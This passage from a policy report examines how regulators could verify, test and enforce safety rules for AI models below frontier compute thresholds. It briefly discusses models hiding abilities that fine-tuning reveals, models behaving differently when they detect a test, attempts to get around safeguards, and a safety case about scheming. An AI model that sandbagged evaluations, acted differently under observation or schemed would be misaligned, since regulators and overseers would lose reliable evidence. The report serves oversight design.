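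A narrow purpose is also not enough by itself. Evo 2 does little except model DNA, but Evo models can design working viruses. So the reply fails both for the coding agent and for a specialised model whose ordinary output could be dangerous.

### Safety frameworks as a substitute

Developers' own safety frameworks deal with some of what the technical standards leave out. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so it is not a detached observer, but it reproduces the companies' own wording for readers to check. It looks for nine elements:

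| Element | Frameworks that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Measures to prevent misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the weights from theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that trigger precautions | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A timetable for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
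| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

A framework with capability thresholds is closer to a performance standard than ISO/IEC 42001 is. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has a threshold for models that give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI commits to not releasing such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. In principle, a tester could find that a model had crossed the threshold and that OpenAI therefore had to reduce the risk before releasing it.

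The least common element, a thorough attempt to bring out a model's abilities during testing, is one of the most important. If testers make only a half-hearted attempt, the model may stay below a threshold it would otherwise cross. Most of the thresholds are descriptions rather than scores, and some of the commitments are soft. xAI's framework, for example, sets out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". METR's count records only whether a framework contains an element, not how demanding the element is or whether the company carries it out.

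Only six of the 12 frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi. The framework of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, contains four of the nine and has no capability thresholds, but it covers insecure code. The larger companies mostly leave insecure code off their lists of severe risks, which focus on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. For the coding agent, combining Cohere's list of risks with OpenAI's kind of threshold would be more useful than either framework alone.

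A developer can also weaken its framework. The complaint by Americans for Responsible Innovation that leading developers have retreated from their commitments has some support in the public record:

- In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to allow itself to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It set conditions, including that it must announce the change.
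- In May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders.
- In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier promise to pause training whenever its safeguards were not ready with a narrower one.

Google DeepMind's case concerns practice rather than wording. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on the model.

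The listed changes all made the companies' commitments easier to meet, and some came just as a commitment was about to become burdensome. Removing a promise that a company cannot keep may be more honest than leaving it, and all 12 frameworks provide for updates because knowledge of the risks is changing. But a regulator could hardly accept a framework as a safety standard if the developer can lower the standard when its model is about to fail.

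California limits this problem for large frontier developers, which must publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model could change any framework it wrote without telling anyone. Lawmakers who wanted to rely on such frameworks below the threshold could require developers to file them before testing and hold each model to the filed version. Developers could then no longer loosen a limit after seeing the score, although they could still choose a lenient one from the start.

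## How a regulator would check compliance before release

Suppose lawmakers set two numerical limits for the coding agent built on the 70-billion-parameter model. The first is that the agent may take an unauthorised action in at most one run in 1,000. The second is that the developer must take extra precautions before release if the agent can exploit at least half of 100 known software flaws, with five attempts at each. The developer plans to sell access to the agent and later publish the weights. The check could have five steps. The amounts of work in the table are assumptions.

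| Step | Evidence | Access needed | How a false claim could come to light | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the tier | Parameters, training tokens, chip-hours | Cloud bills, training logs | The figures disagree with each other | 1 |
| Review the documents | Risk assessment, test reports, incident records | Unredacted files, raw test logs, staff | The logs contain failures that the reports omit | 2 |
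| Test the model | The evaluator's own results | The model without safeguards; the weights, if the developer will publish them | The evaluator's scores differ from the developer's | 5 |
| Examine the safeguards and the developer's controls | Attempts to get around the safeguards; security and monitoring records | The finished product, monitoring logs, staff | Monitoring misses misuse that the evaluator staged | 3 |
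| Record the decision and its conditions | Exact version, test set-up, permitted form of release | A digital fingerprint of the weights | The released model has a different fingerprint | 1 |

That makes 12 person-weeks, or three weeks for a team of four.

### Confirming the training compute

The EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none has an independent technical way to verify those figures. But cloud companies already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing, and a regulator could ask for those records.

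On the European Commission's assumptions, the cloud bill for training the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens should show about 11.7 million chip-hours. If the developer reported 15 trillion tokens but trained the model on 24 trillion, which would take it past the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the bill would show about 18.7 million. The developer could claim that the extra hours arose because its chips ran at 31% of their top speed instead of 50%. To check that claim, the regulator would need the training logs, which show how many tokens the chips processed each second.

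One cloud provider's bills do not show what a developer ran on its own chips or with another provider. Software can help find undeclared training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one set of experiments in which software recognised AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy. However, researchers have not systematically tested such software against developers who disguise their work. Electricity meters are harder to fool but show less about what the chips are doing. If each chip draws about a kilowatt, including cooling, a seven-week training run on 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts throughout, but a large climate simulation could produce a similar reading.

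An inspector could check more directly by repeating part of the training. Developers save snapshots of a model during training, so the inspector could start from one, train on the declared data and see whether the result matches the next. Repeating 1% of the run would take about 117,000 chip-hours, or $234,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The method also needs more research before regulators can rely on it, so for now it makes sense only when the ordinary records conflict.

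The regulator should spend the most effort on models that developers report as just below a threshold. The example model deserves a careful check because its reported compute is 63% of the EU threshold. It would exceed the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP only if its true compute were sixteen times the reported figure, and the regulator would notice an error that large from the bills alone.

### Testing the model and its safeguards

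The developer reports that the agent exploited 20% of the flaws, but according to the raw logs it had one attempt at each, while the standard specifies five. The developer may have made an honest mistake, but a regulator who read only the report would have missed the discrepancy. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld bad results. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation expects California to enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases unless outsiders verify what companies report.

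The evaluator then runs the test itself, using a version of the agent without safeguards. If it used the public interface and the agent refused to attack a practice server, the evaluator could not tell whether the agent lacked the ability or its safeguards had blocked the attack. Given five attempts at each flaw, the version without safeguards exploits 67% of the flaws, well above the limit.

An evaluator who has the weights can also briefly retrain the model on examples of hacking. If the score jumps, the model probably had an ability that ordinary prompting missed or that the developer had hidden. Anyone could do the same once the weights are public, so an evaluator needs access to any model whose weights the developer intends to publish. That developer can hardly refuse on grounds of secrecy, but a company that will keep its weights private has a stronger case, and the evaluator may have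 to work on its premises. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material on site to only some of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

The evaluator tests the safeguards by sending the finished product 200 disguised requests for help with an attack, without warning the staff who monitor it. If the developer claims to catch 95% of such requests but its logs contain only 60 alerts, the claim is false. The evaluator can also ask engineers separately who can download the weights, then compare their answers with the access records.

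If the agent stays within the limit on unauthorised actions, the regulator could allow the developer to sell access, provided the developer verifies the identity of customers who want security tools and monitors how they use them. The regulator should not allow the developer to publish the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could run the agent without either precaution. The decision would identify the model by a hash, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. It would also list the assumptions the regulator relied on, such as which tools the agent has. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that findings lapse automatically when key assumptions stop being true.

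A developer determined to deceive the regulator might still pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it describes as the best of current practice, evaluators rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. The paper recommends at least the lowest level for general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. That would include some models below the legal compute thresholds, since the best open-weight models are only a few months behind.

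### Who could do the work

The developer is the cheapest choice to run the required tests and assemble the records, and it knows the model best. But it has an obvious reason to judge its own model leniently when a result is close to the limit.

An outside evaluator can review the developer's work afresh, but the developer is still its customer. Accreditation would add some evidence that the evaluator is competent. Few such evaluators are available. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist, and Khan (2026), writing about OpenAI's proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, reaches the same conclusion about auditors.

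California has started to build such a system. Governor Newsom has signed two bills, according to CIO Dive. One covers how outside organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither bill sets a safety limit that an evaluator could apply to the 70-billion-parameter model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that audits work best against a defined set of expectations.

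A government institute does not depend on developers for income, and it can use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. But Sexton points out that agencies can take years to act while developers release models every few months, and that a government with the power to stop a release may use it for political reasons. He cites the June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models, which came after another company reported that it had found a way around one model's safeguards. The government had not systematically compared Anthropic's models with rival models.

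### What government institutes do now

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has the strongest powers. If a developer's documents are not enough to assess its compliance, Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate the model through its programming interface, source code or other technical means, or to appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also evaluate models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, but none of the duties it would check for those models concerns dangerous abilities.

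The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, and no statute requires developers to take part. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also depends on voluntary agreements.

CAISI has very little money for its tasks. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put its funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, from a $10 million appropriation and part of a loan. The appropriation was the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need close to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told lawmakers that evaluators are hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector.

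Outside estimates vary with what CAISI would have to do:

- The Institute for Progress estimates $26 million a year for basic evaluations and standards, and $84 million for everything that the administration's AI Action Plan asks of CAISI on preparing for advanced AI.
- Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre with its own high-security computing, at $67–155 million a year plus $155–275 million to set up.

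Britain spends a far larger share of its government budget on AI evaluation than the United States does. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match that share. None of the American estimates includes the cost of routine checks on several hundred smaller models.

### Two designs from developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed a way to evaluate frontier models. Neither proposal is for smaller models, but a lawmaker could borrow from both.

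| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main evaluator | CAISI, before public release | At least one independent evaluator, at regular intervals |
| What the evaluator examines | The model's abilities, its safeguards and the risks that remain | The developer's unredacted risk report, its most capable models and its safeguards |
| Other assurance | Yearly outside audit; periodic assessments by organisations that CAISI certifies | The developer certifies each year that it followed its safety framework |
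| What the public learns | CAISI's findings and how the developer responded | The evaluator's review, including any disagreement about risk |
| Can anyone block a release? | CAISI cannot | Possibly, by several routes |
| If the evaluation is late | The developer may release without penalty | An agency could act against a developer whose evaluation is missing |

OpenAI proposes making the evaluation mandatory only once CAISI has the staff and expertise to carry it out. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, which would put some commercial pressure on developers.

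Khan objects most strongly to the deadline, because the evaluation would have the least effect when CAISI was busiest. If CAISI misses the deadline, she suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission to release the model. This matters even more for smaller models because there are so many of them. If developers submitted 300 in a year and CAISI could check 40, a deadline like OpenAI's would allow the other 260 to be released unchecked, which would be an especially poor default for open-weight models.

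Anthropic leaves more of the decision about enforcement to lawmakers. In the strongest version, an agency could act if the developer's reports were missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified, was not independent, had too little time or access, or found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, prohibit further releases until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court, with temporary orders for emergencies. They could also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk.

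Khan describes Anthropic's proposal as a regime in which the government can block or reverse releases. That is true of the strongest version, but Anthropic also says governments could start with a lighter one. The evaluator in Anthropic's proposal mainly reviews the developer's six-monthly report on overall risk and need not test each model before release. OpenAI's design is therefore closer to a pre-release check, while Anthropic's gives the government more power to act on a bad result. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it would be best to combine OpenAI's timing with the government power to stop a release that Anthropic proposes, at least when the developer plans to publish the weights.

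### The audits promised to the White House

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire outside auditors in a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems by accident.

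On 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines. They promised to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. The internal team and a plan for the controls are due the same day. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then.

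The auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards exist. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

The accord may affect smaller models mainly by changing the supply of auditors. Demand from six rich companies could lead accounting and security firms to train more auditors, which would eventually help everyone. In the short run, though, those companies may hire most of the competent auditors, and the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model would have to wait or settle for someone less experienced.

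### How many checks a year

Any yearly count of below-threshold models is a rough guess. The CSIS figures are three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, or five times as many at a tenth of the compute. If that pattern continues, there are about 75 models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP and 375 between 10²³ and 10²⁴. Those 450 models accumulated over roughly three years, an average of 150 a year. Allowing for undisclosed models and more frequent releases, 300 a year is a reasonable working figure, though the true number could easily be half or double that.

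At 12 person-weeks each, and 46 working weeks in a year:

300 × 12 ÷ 46 ≈ 78 full-time evaluators

The Institute for Progress estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so 78 would cost $27 million, the same amount the White House requested for CAISI's entire 2027 budget. CAISI's 2026 funding would pay for 43 such employees if the agency bought no computing and did nothing else, but it already has frontier and foreign models to test. A more thorough check, at $1 million per model, would cost $300 million a year.

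These figures leave out adapted versions. If people published 100,000 of them a year and each took only three days to check, checking them would take about 1,300 evaluators. Even to check only original models, an agency would need more staff than CAISI can now afford, or a way to do fewer full checks.

### Doing fewer full checks

The regulator could accept a signed declaration for each of the 300 models and fully check 30 at random, which would take about eight evaluators. If a developer made one false declaration, the regulator would have a 10% chance of checking that model. If it made five, the chance of checking at least one of them would be 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Random checks would therefore deter a company that releases models regularly more than a start-up with a single product. For open-weight models, the regulator would have to choose its sample before release.

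Automated tests would let the regulator screen every model. Suppose a standard set of tests takes three days of staff time per model and clears 80% of the models. Screening would need about four people and full checks of the other 60 models about 16, so the regulator would need 20 evaluators instead of 78. It could also reuse many of the tests it had already written for frontier models. In its larger scenario, the Institute for Progress budgets $24.6 million a year for developing evaluations and standards, compared with $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field. The institute expects tests to last for many years without major updates, which seems optimistic given how quickly models have mastered earlier ones.

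Automation also has limits, because evaluators often have to try several scaffolds to find out what a model can do, and read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to learn whether it failed because a question was faulty. A screening test should therefore trigger a full check well before a model reaches the legal limit. If the limit is 50% of the flaws, the screen might use 25%. AI could do some of the reading, and OpenAI suggests using it in assessments, but people would still need to check a sample of its judgements.

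Accredited laboratories are the third way to cope, and the case for them is stronger below the threshold, where 300 models a year would be too many for the government to assess itself. Khan argues that private assessors make sense when the government has too much work to do itself, but she doubts that this is true of about five frontier developers, whom the government could assess faster and more independently.

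The three methods work best together. Every developer would sign a declaration and submit its model for automated screening. Accredited laboratories would fully check the models that the screening flagged and a random sample of the rest. The government would write the tests, repeat some of the laboratories' work, and handle hazards that require classified knowledge. The government would need perhaps ten evaluators for this, plus test writers, which a modestly larger CAISI could provide.

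### Keeping evaluators independent

A developer that can choose its evaluator will tend to choose a lenient one. This practice, called evaluator shopping, can defeat a check even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a borderline model has a 50% chance of passing with each of five evaluators, and their judgements are independent. If the developer can keep trying until one evaluator passes the model, the chance of success is 97% (1 − 0.5⁵).

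The most direct remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators, for example on how rigorously they explain their conclusions in public, and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggests exploring licences for evaluators, although its later draft bill did not require them. A regulator could also require evaluators to register each check before they start, so that a developer could not hide a failed attempt.

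Evaluators assigned at random could still go easy on the whole industry, because it pays them. Sexton warns that private verifiers could become rubber stamps for the laboratories that pay them. Anthropic proposes paying evaluators from a common fund to which all developers contribute. Developers of original models should be able to afford this, since twelve person-weeks of evaluation cost about $91,000, or 0.4% of the $23 million it takes to train the 70-billion-parameter model. Contributions could rise with training compute, so that developers of the smallest models pay less.

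Conflicts of interest can also arise when staff move between evaluators and developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that evaluators disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a developer. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", similar to the board that oversees US accounting firms, which could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. These rules would shrink an already small pool of evaluators. If only three laboratories can test for hacking ability and two have recently employed the developer's staff, only one is left and the regulator cannot choose at random. In the early years the regulator may have to accept some conflicts and publish them, or do more of the checks itself.

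A government institute would have conflicts of interest too. Khan thinks it will have to hire people from frontier developers, because hardly anyone else has the expertise, and would therefore need rules on when staff must recuse themselves. She is also concerned that developers would help design the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on measuring how much AI is speeding up its own development, and an institute that relied on their methods could give official approval to the industry's preferences. Khan would have CAISI publish its methods, get independent researchers to validate them and keep the final decision on their content. That would also help smaller developers, who are unlikely to take part when the largest companies discuss what counts as dangerous.

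## What a passed check proves and what must follow release

Even an independent and competent evaluator cannot rule out rare failures with a limited number of tests. If the coding agent built on the 70-billion-parameter model completes 300 test runs without taking an unauthorised action, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

If the agent fails in a share p of its runs, and each run is independent of the others, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence:

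(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, an evaluator who sees no failures in 300 tests can be 95% confident that the agent's true failure rate is at most about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. But if customers run the agent a million times a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. To be confident of no more than one failure a day, the evaluator would need 3 million runs without a failure.

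A pass should therefore reassure a regulator much more about common failures than about rare ones. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent has a fault that deletes a customer's files in one run in 10,000. An agent with that fault would still pass all 300 tests 97% of the time, so a pass should lower the regulator's estimate only to 19.5%. If the fault exists, customers would encounter it about 100 times a day. The same 300 runs would almost certainly expose a fault that occurs in one run in 50.

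*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use a small test to predict the worst result across many more questions. The researchers measure how likely each question is to produce a harmful answer, even if it has not yet produced one. They then extrapolate how the highest of these probabilities rises as they add questions. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst result among 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Such forecasts are useful as warnings, but a tenfold error is large when the law sets a specific numerical limit. The method also assumes that real users ask the same kinds of questions as testers.

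### Why real tests prove less than the formula suggests

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but evaluators often run the same task several times. If the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and the agent nearly always behaves the same way on each repeat, the evaluator effectively has only 30 independent results. The bound then rises from 1% to about 10%.

Users also give the agent a different mix of tasks than testers do. Suppose the agent takes an unauthorised action in 0.5 of every 1,000 routine edits and in 10 of every 1,000 changes to a live system. If 2% of the test tasks involve live systems, the overall rate is about 0.7 per 1,000, which is within the limit of 1 per 1,000. If customers use the same agent on live systems 20% of the time, the rate is 2.4 per 1,000, which exceeds the limit.

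In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) would define a pass as a failure rate for one exact configuration and a stated mix of uses, and would give it an expiry date. The developer states the mix, so it has a reason to choose an easy one. To counter this, deVadoss suggests a penalty that grows with the gap between the stated mix and actual use. He proves that no finite penalty of this kind makes complete honesty the most profitable choice, though a larger one narrows the gap. His evidence comes from mathematics and simulations, and he tested no real AI system.

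Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. More tests of the same kind don't solve this problem, because they only measure more precisely how the model behaves in tests. The 95% confidence level no longer applies to what customers will experience, and nobody can correct for the difference without knowing how large it is.

### What can end a pass

A passed check applies to the version that the evaluator tested. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes how improving one AI system can cause problems in another. In its hypothetical hospital, one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The second system hasn't changed, but it now receives scores unlike those it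 was validated on and may miss patients who are getting worse.

The effects of retraining are harder to predict. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) say they know of no technique that can predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. The amount of data is a poor guide. Lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge have seen institutions quickly change what open-weight models could do by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets.

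EU law treats changes to high-risk systems quite differently from changes to general-purpose models. Once the postponed high-risk rules apply, a high-risk system will need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Whoever makes the change becomes the legal provider. CERRE notes that under the EU's general product guidance, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. Changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start don't count as substantial modifications, so a provider can save itself work later by including a wide range of changes in the original assessment.

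Anyone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on duties under the model rules only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, they have to document only the modification, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A third of the original compute would train the 70-billion-parameter model on another 5 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of hacking material would use one fifty-thousandth of that amount and have no duties under the model rules, even if the result were far more dangerous than the original.

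The one-third rule determines who has to keep the paperwork, but it would be a bad rule for deciding when to repeat a safety check. CERRE also points out that general-purpose systems have no initial assessment with which to compare a changed version. A check before release would supply that baseline. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that an evaluator could then either compare the two versions' abilities or their answers to individual questions, or rely on indicators that take less work to measure, such as the amount of retraining. Comparing individual answers is worth the extra work because two versions can have the same score but fail on different tasks.

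A regulator could then match the new check to the change:

| Change to the agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Faster hardware, or a repair that should not affect behaviour | Record it and compare a sample of answers |
| Retraining within limits declared in advance | Automated screening |
| New tools, or more freedom to act without approval | Repeat the test for unauthorised actions |
| Different safeguards | Repeat the attempts to get around them |
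| A different underlying model | Full check |
| Publication of the weights | Full check beforehand, including brief retraining by the evaluator |
| Many small updates | Full check once a year |

The last row follows a suggestion by CERRE, which worries that minor updates could add up to a major one. Eight updates that each raise the rate of unauthorised actions by a tenth would take an agent from 0.5 per 1,000 to just over the limit. CERRE would otherwise leave routine updates alone. That would benefit Apple and Microsoft, which are among the members that supported or contributed to its series, but a full check after every weekly update would be unworkable.

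Such a table doesn't help with copies of an open-weight model, because the people who change them may be anonymous and have no reason to report their changes. The original check therefore has to allow for what those people are likely to do.

Frequent checks also raise the chance of a wrongful pass. A test with a 5% error rate will wrongly pass an agent exactly at the legal limit one time in 20, so over ten checks the chance of at least one wrongful pass is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The regulator could halve the permitted error at each check, but by the tenth the agent would need about 9,900 clean runs instead of 3,000. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs would pass the 3,000-run test 74% of the time but the 9,900-run test only 37% of the time. deVadoss also analyses a method that restores some of the permitted error after each pass. This keeps later checks passable and limits the proportion of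 passes that are wrong, but not the chance that at least one is. He treats the choice between the two methods as a trade-off.

### Finding problems after release

A fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs would probably not appear in a test of 300 runs, but it would appear about 100 times on the first day that the agent runs a million times. Real use is therefore the best source of evidence on rare failures, provided that someone notices them and reports them to the regulator.

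The EU and American laws on frontier and systemic-risk models do not require developers to report incidents involving models below the compute thresholds. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues regard incident reports as evidence for future policy, and say that California still has to make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. The same reasoning applies to smaller models. A short reporting duty would take their developers little work, because a developer with no serious incidents would have nothing to send.

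Regulators would need to know how much people use a model as well as how often it fails. Five hundred incidents in 30 million runs is a much better record than 500 in 300,000. Nor is a falling number always good news, as deVadoss shows, because a company can reduce incidents to zero by withdrawing a useful product. Suppose the agent fails in three tasks per 1,000, a human programmer fails in one, and each failure costs $1,000. Replacing the agent prevents $2 of damage per task. If the programmer costs $50 more per task, customers are worse off. (This reasoning suits deleted files and broken websites. It does not suit a failure that could kill people.)

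Developers may not report everything, so authorities also need to examine products already on sale, which is called market surveillance. Under the AI Act, national authorities will do this for high-risk systems, and they can overrule a company that has wrongly classified its system as low-risk. For the coding agent, an official could buy an ordinary subscription, repeat some of the original tests and compare the scores.

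A spot check on real work would be more informative. deVadoss proposes that an auditor randomly choose which of the agent's future tasks to examine, and lock in the choice without revealing it. After the agent has done the work, the auditor reveals the list and judges the results. The sample then reflects how customers use the agent. However, the auditor must be independent, and customers may object to strangers reading their code. Auditors also cannot use this method on a model that people run on their own computers.

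Some violations leave no trace in the product. If a manager tells staff to delete the failed runs before sending the logs to the regulator, an employee may be the only person who can expose it. Whistleblowers need protection from dismissal and a confidential way to report. In a company of 20 people, though, the employer can often guess who spoke, so these protections will probably work less well at small developers than at large ones.

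A regulator that confirms a serious fault needs a way to get the product out of use. The developer of a hosted agent can switch it off or return to an earlier version within hours. If the weights are published, the regulator can ask the main download sites to remove the model, which slows its spread but does not affect existing copies.

### Making non-compliance unprofitable

A company that cares only about money will comply if cheating costs more on average than it saves:

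chance of an audit × chance that the audit detects the violation × penalty > saving from non-compliance

Suppose the regulator audits 10% of developers, each audit has a 50% chance of detecting a violation, and a developer saves $2 million by not complying. The penalty must then exceed $40 million:

0.10 × 0.50 × penalty > $2 million

If the saving were €2 million and the probabilities were the same, the EU's €15 million fine for general-purpose models would not be enough. Under the alternative maximum of 3% of turnover, only a company with more than about €1.3 billion in turnover could face a fine above €40 million.

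Lawmakers can raise the penalty for violations or the chance of catching them, and improving detection is usually the better investment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with India's data-protection law. In its example, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, while a company that gets caught loses 2.5 billion in fines and 1 billion in reputational damage. Complying is therefore cheaper once the chance of getting caught exceeds 2.9%. The paper concludes that a regulator that lacks the resources to detect violations will get poor compliance even under a well-drafted law. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether companies remove deleted data from their AI models, finds that beyond a certain point larger fines bring little extra compliance.

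The Indian example assumes that the regulator imposes the maximum fine, which is optimistic. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures, because no governance system can prevent every failure. If the typical fine were a quarter of the maximum, the maximum in the first example would have to be $160 million.

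Fines have the same weakness as liability, because a small firm can lose no more than its assets. For a company with $5 million in assets and a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected loss is at most $250,000, an eighth of what it saves by cheating. *AI Model Registries* (2024) discusses fines in proportion to turnover, since a fixed fine that suits a large laboratory could ruin an academic team. Proportional fines are fairer, but they weaken deterrence further. A 4% fine on a firm with $5 million in turnover is $200,000, so with a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected loss is only $10,000.

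Making cheating easier to detect and compliance cheaper would work better. If the regulator checked every release by small firms, with the same 50% chance of detecting a violation, the company with $5 million in assets would face an expected loss of $2.5 million to save $2 million. If the 12-person-week check, at about $91,000, were its only compliance cost, a penalty of just over $1.8 million would be enough even if the regulator audited one developer in ten. Automated screening helps with both, because the regulator can run it on every model at little cost to the developer.

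Courts can also order a company to stop, which works even if the company has no money. *AI Model Registries* recommends such orders, rather than fines, as the main way to enforce registration. For an open-weight model, the order has to come before publication, so a check before release is hardest to replace for these models.

### Safety cases

So far the check has consisted of tests with fixed limits. In a safety case, the developer instead argues that its system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the safety objective, the argument that the system meets it, the evidence for the argument, and the scope within which it holds. For the coding agent, the developer might argue that criminals could not use it for serious attacks because customers must verify their identity and staff monitor suspicious use. The scope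 would then exclude publishing the weights.

This approach can deal with risks that are too rare to measure. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in 10 million or more per year. No feasible number of test runs could show that the risk is below that limit, so the developer would instead argue that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event, and support the claim with tests and expert opinion. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, plus some further training, and requires a new safety case once the model has exceeded these allowances. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likewise calls for safety cases to cover a system's whole life, not only its release.

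Industries such as nuclear power and rail have used safety cases for decades. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way. Critics fear that a long, well-organised document gives false assurance. A safety case also requires the regulator to judge each argument on its merits. Fixed rules are easier to enforce consistently and usually cheaper to satisfy.

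An outside review of Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much work that can take. DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. They found that it did not define severe harm or make clear whether "the model" included the tools attached to it. The case also assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers gave a counterexample that a checklist would probably have missed, the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone trying to hide anything.

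The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs $350,000 a year, so four person-months cost about $117,000. The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model could afford this, since it is 0.5% of the model's training cost. But the developer would also have to pay people to write the case, and the DeepMind review covered only one kind of risk. The shortage of reviewers is a bigger obstacle. Reviewing one such case for each of 300 models a year would take 100 people, more than the 78 needed for full checks. Buhl and colleagues consider safety cases most suitable where there are few developers, all with ample resources. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) warns more generally that putting the burden of proof on developers may raise the cost of entering the market and favour large incumbents.

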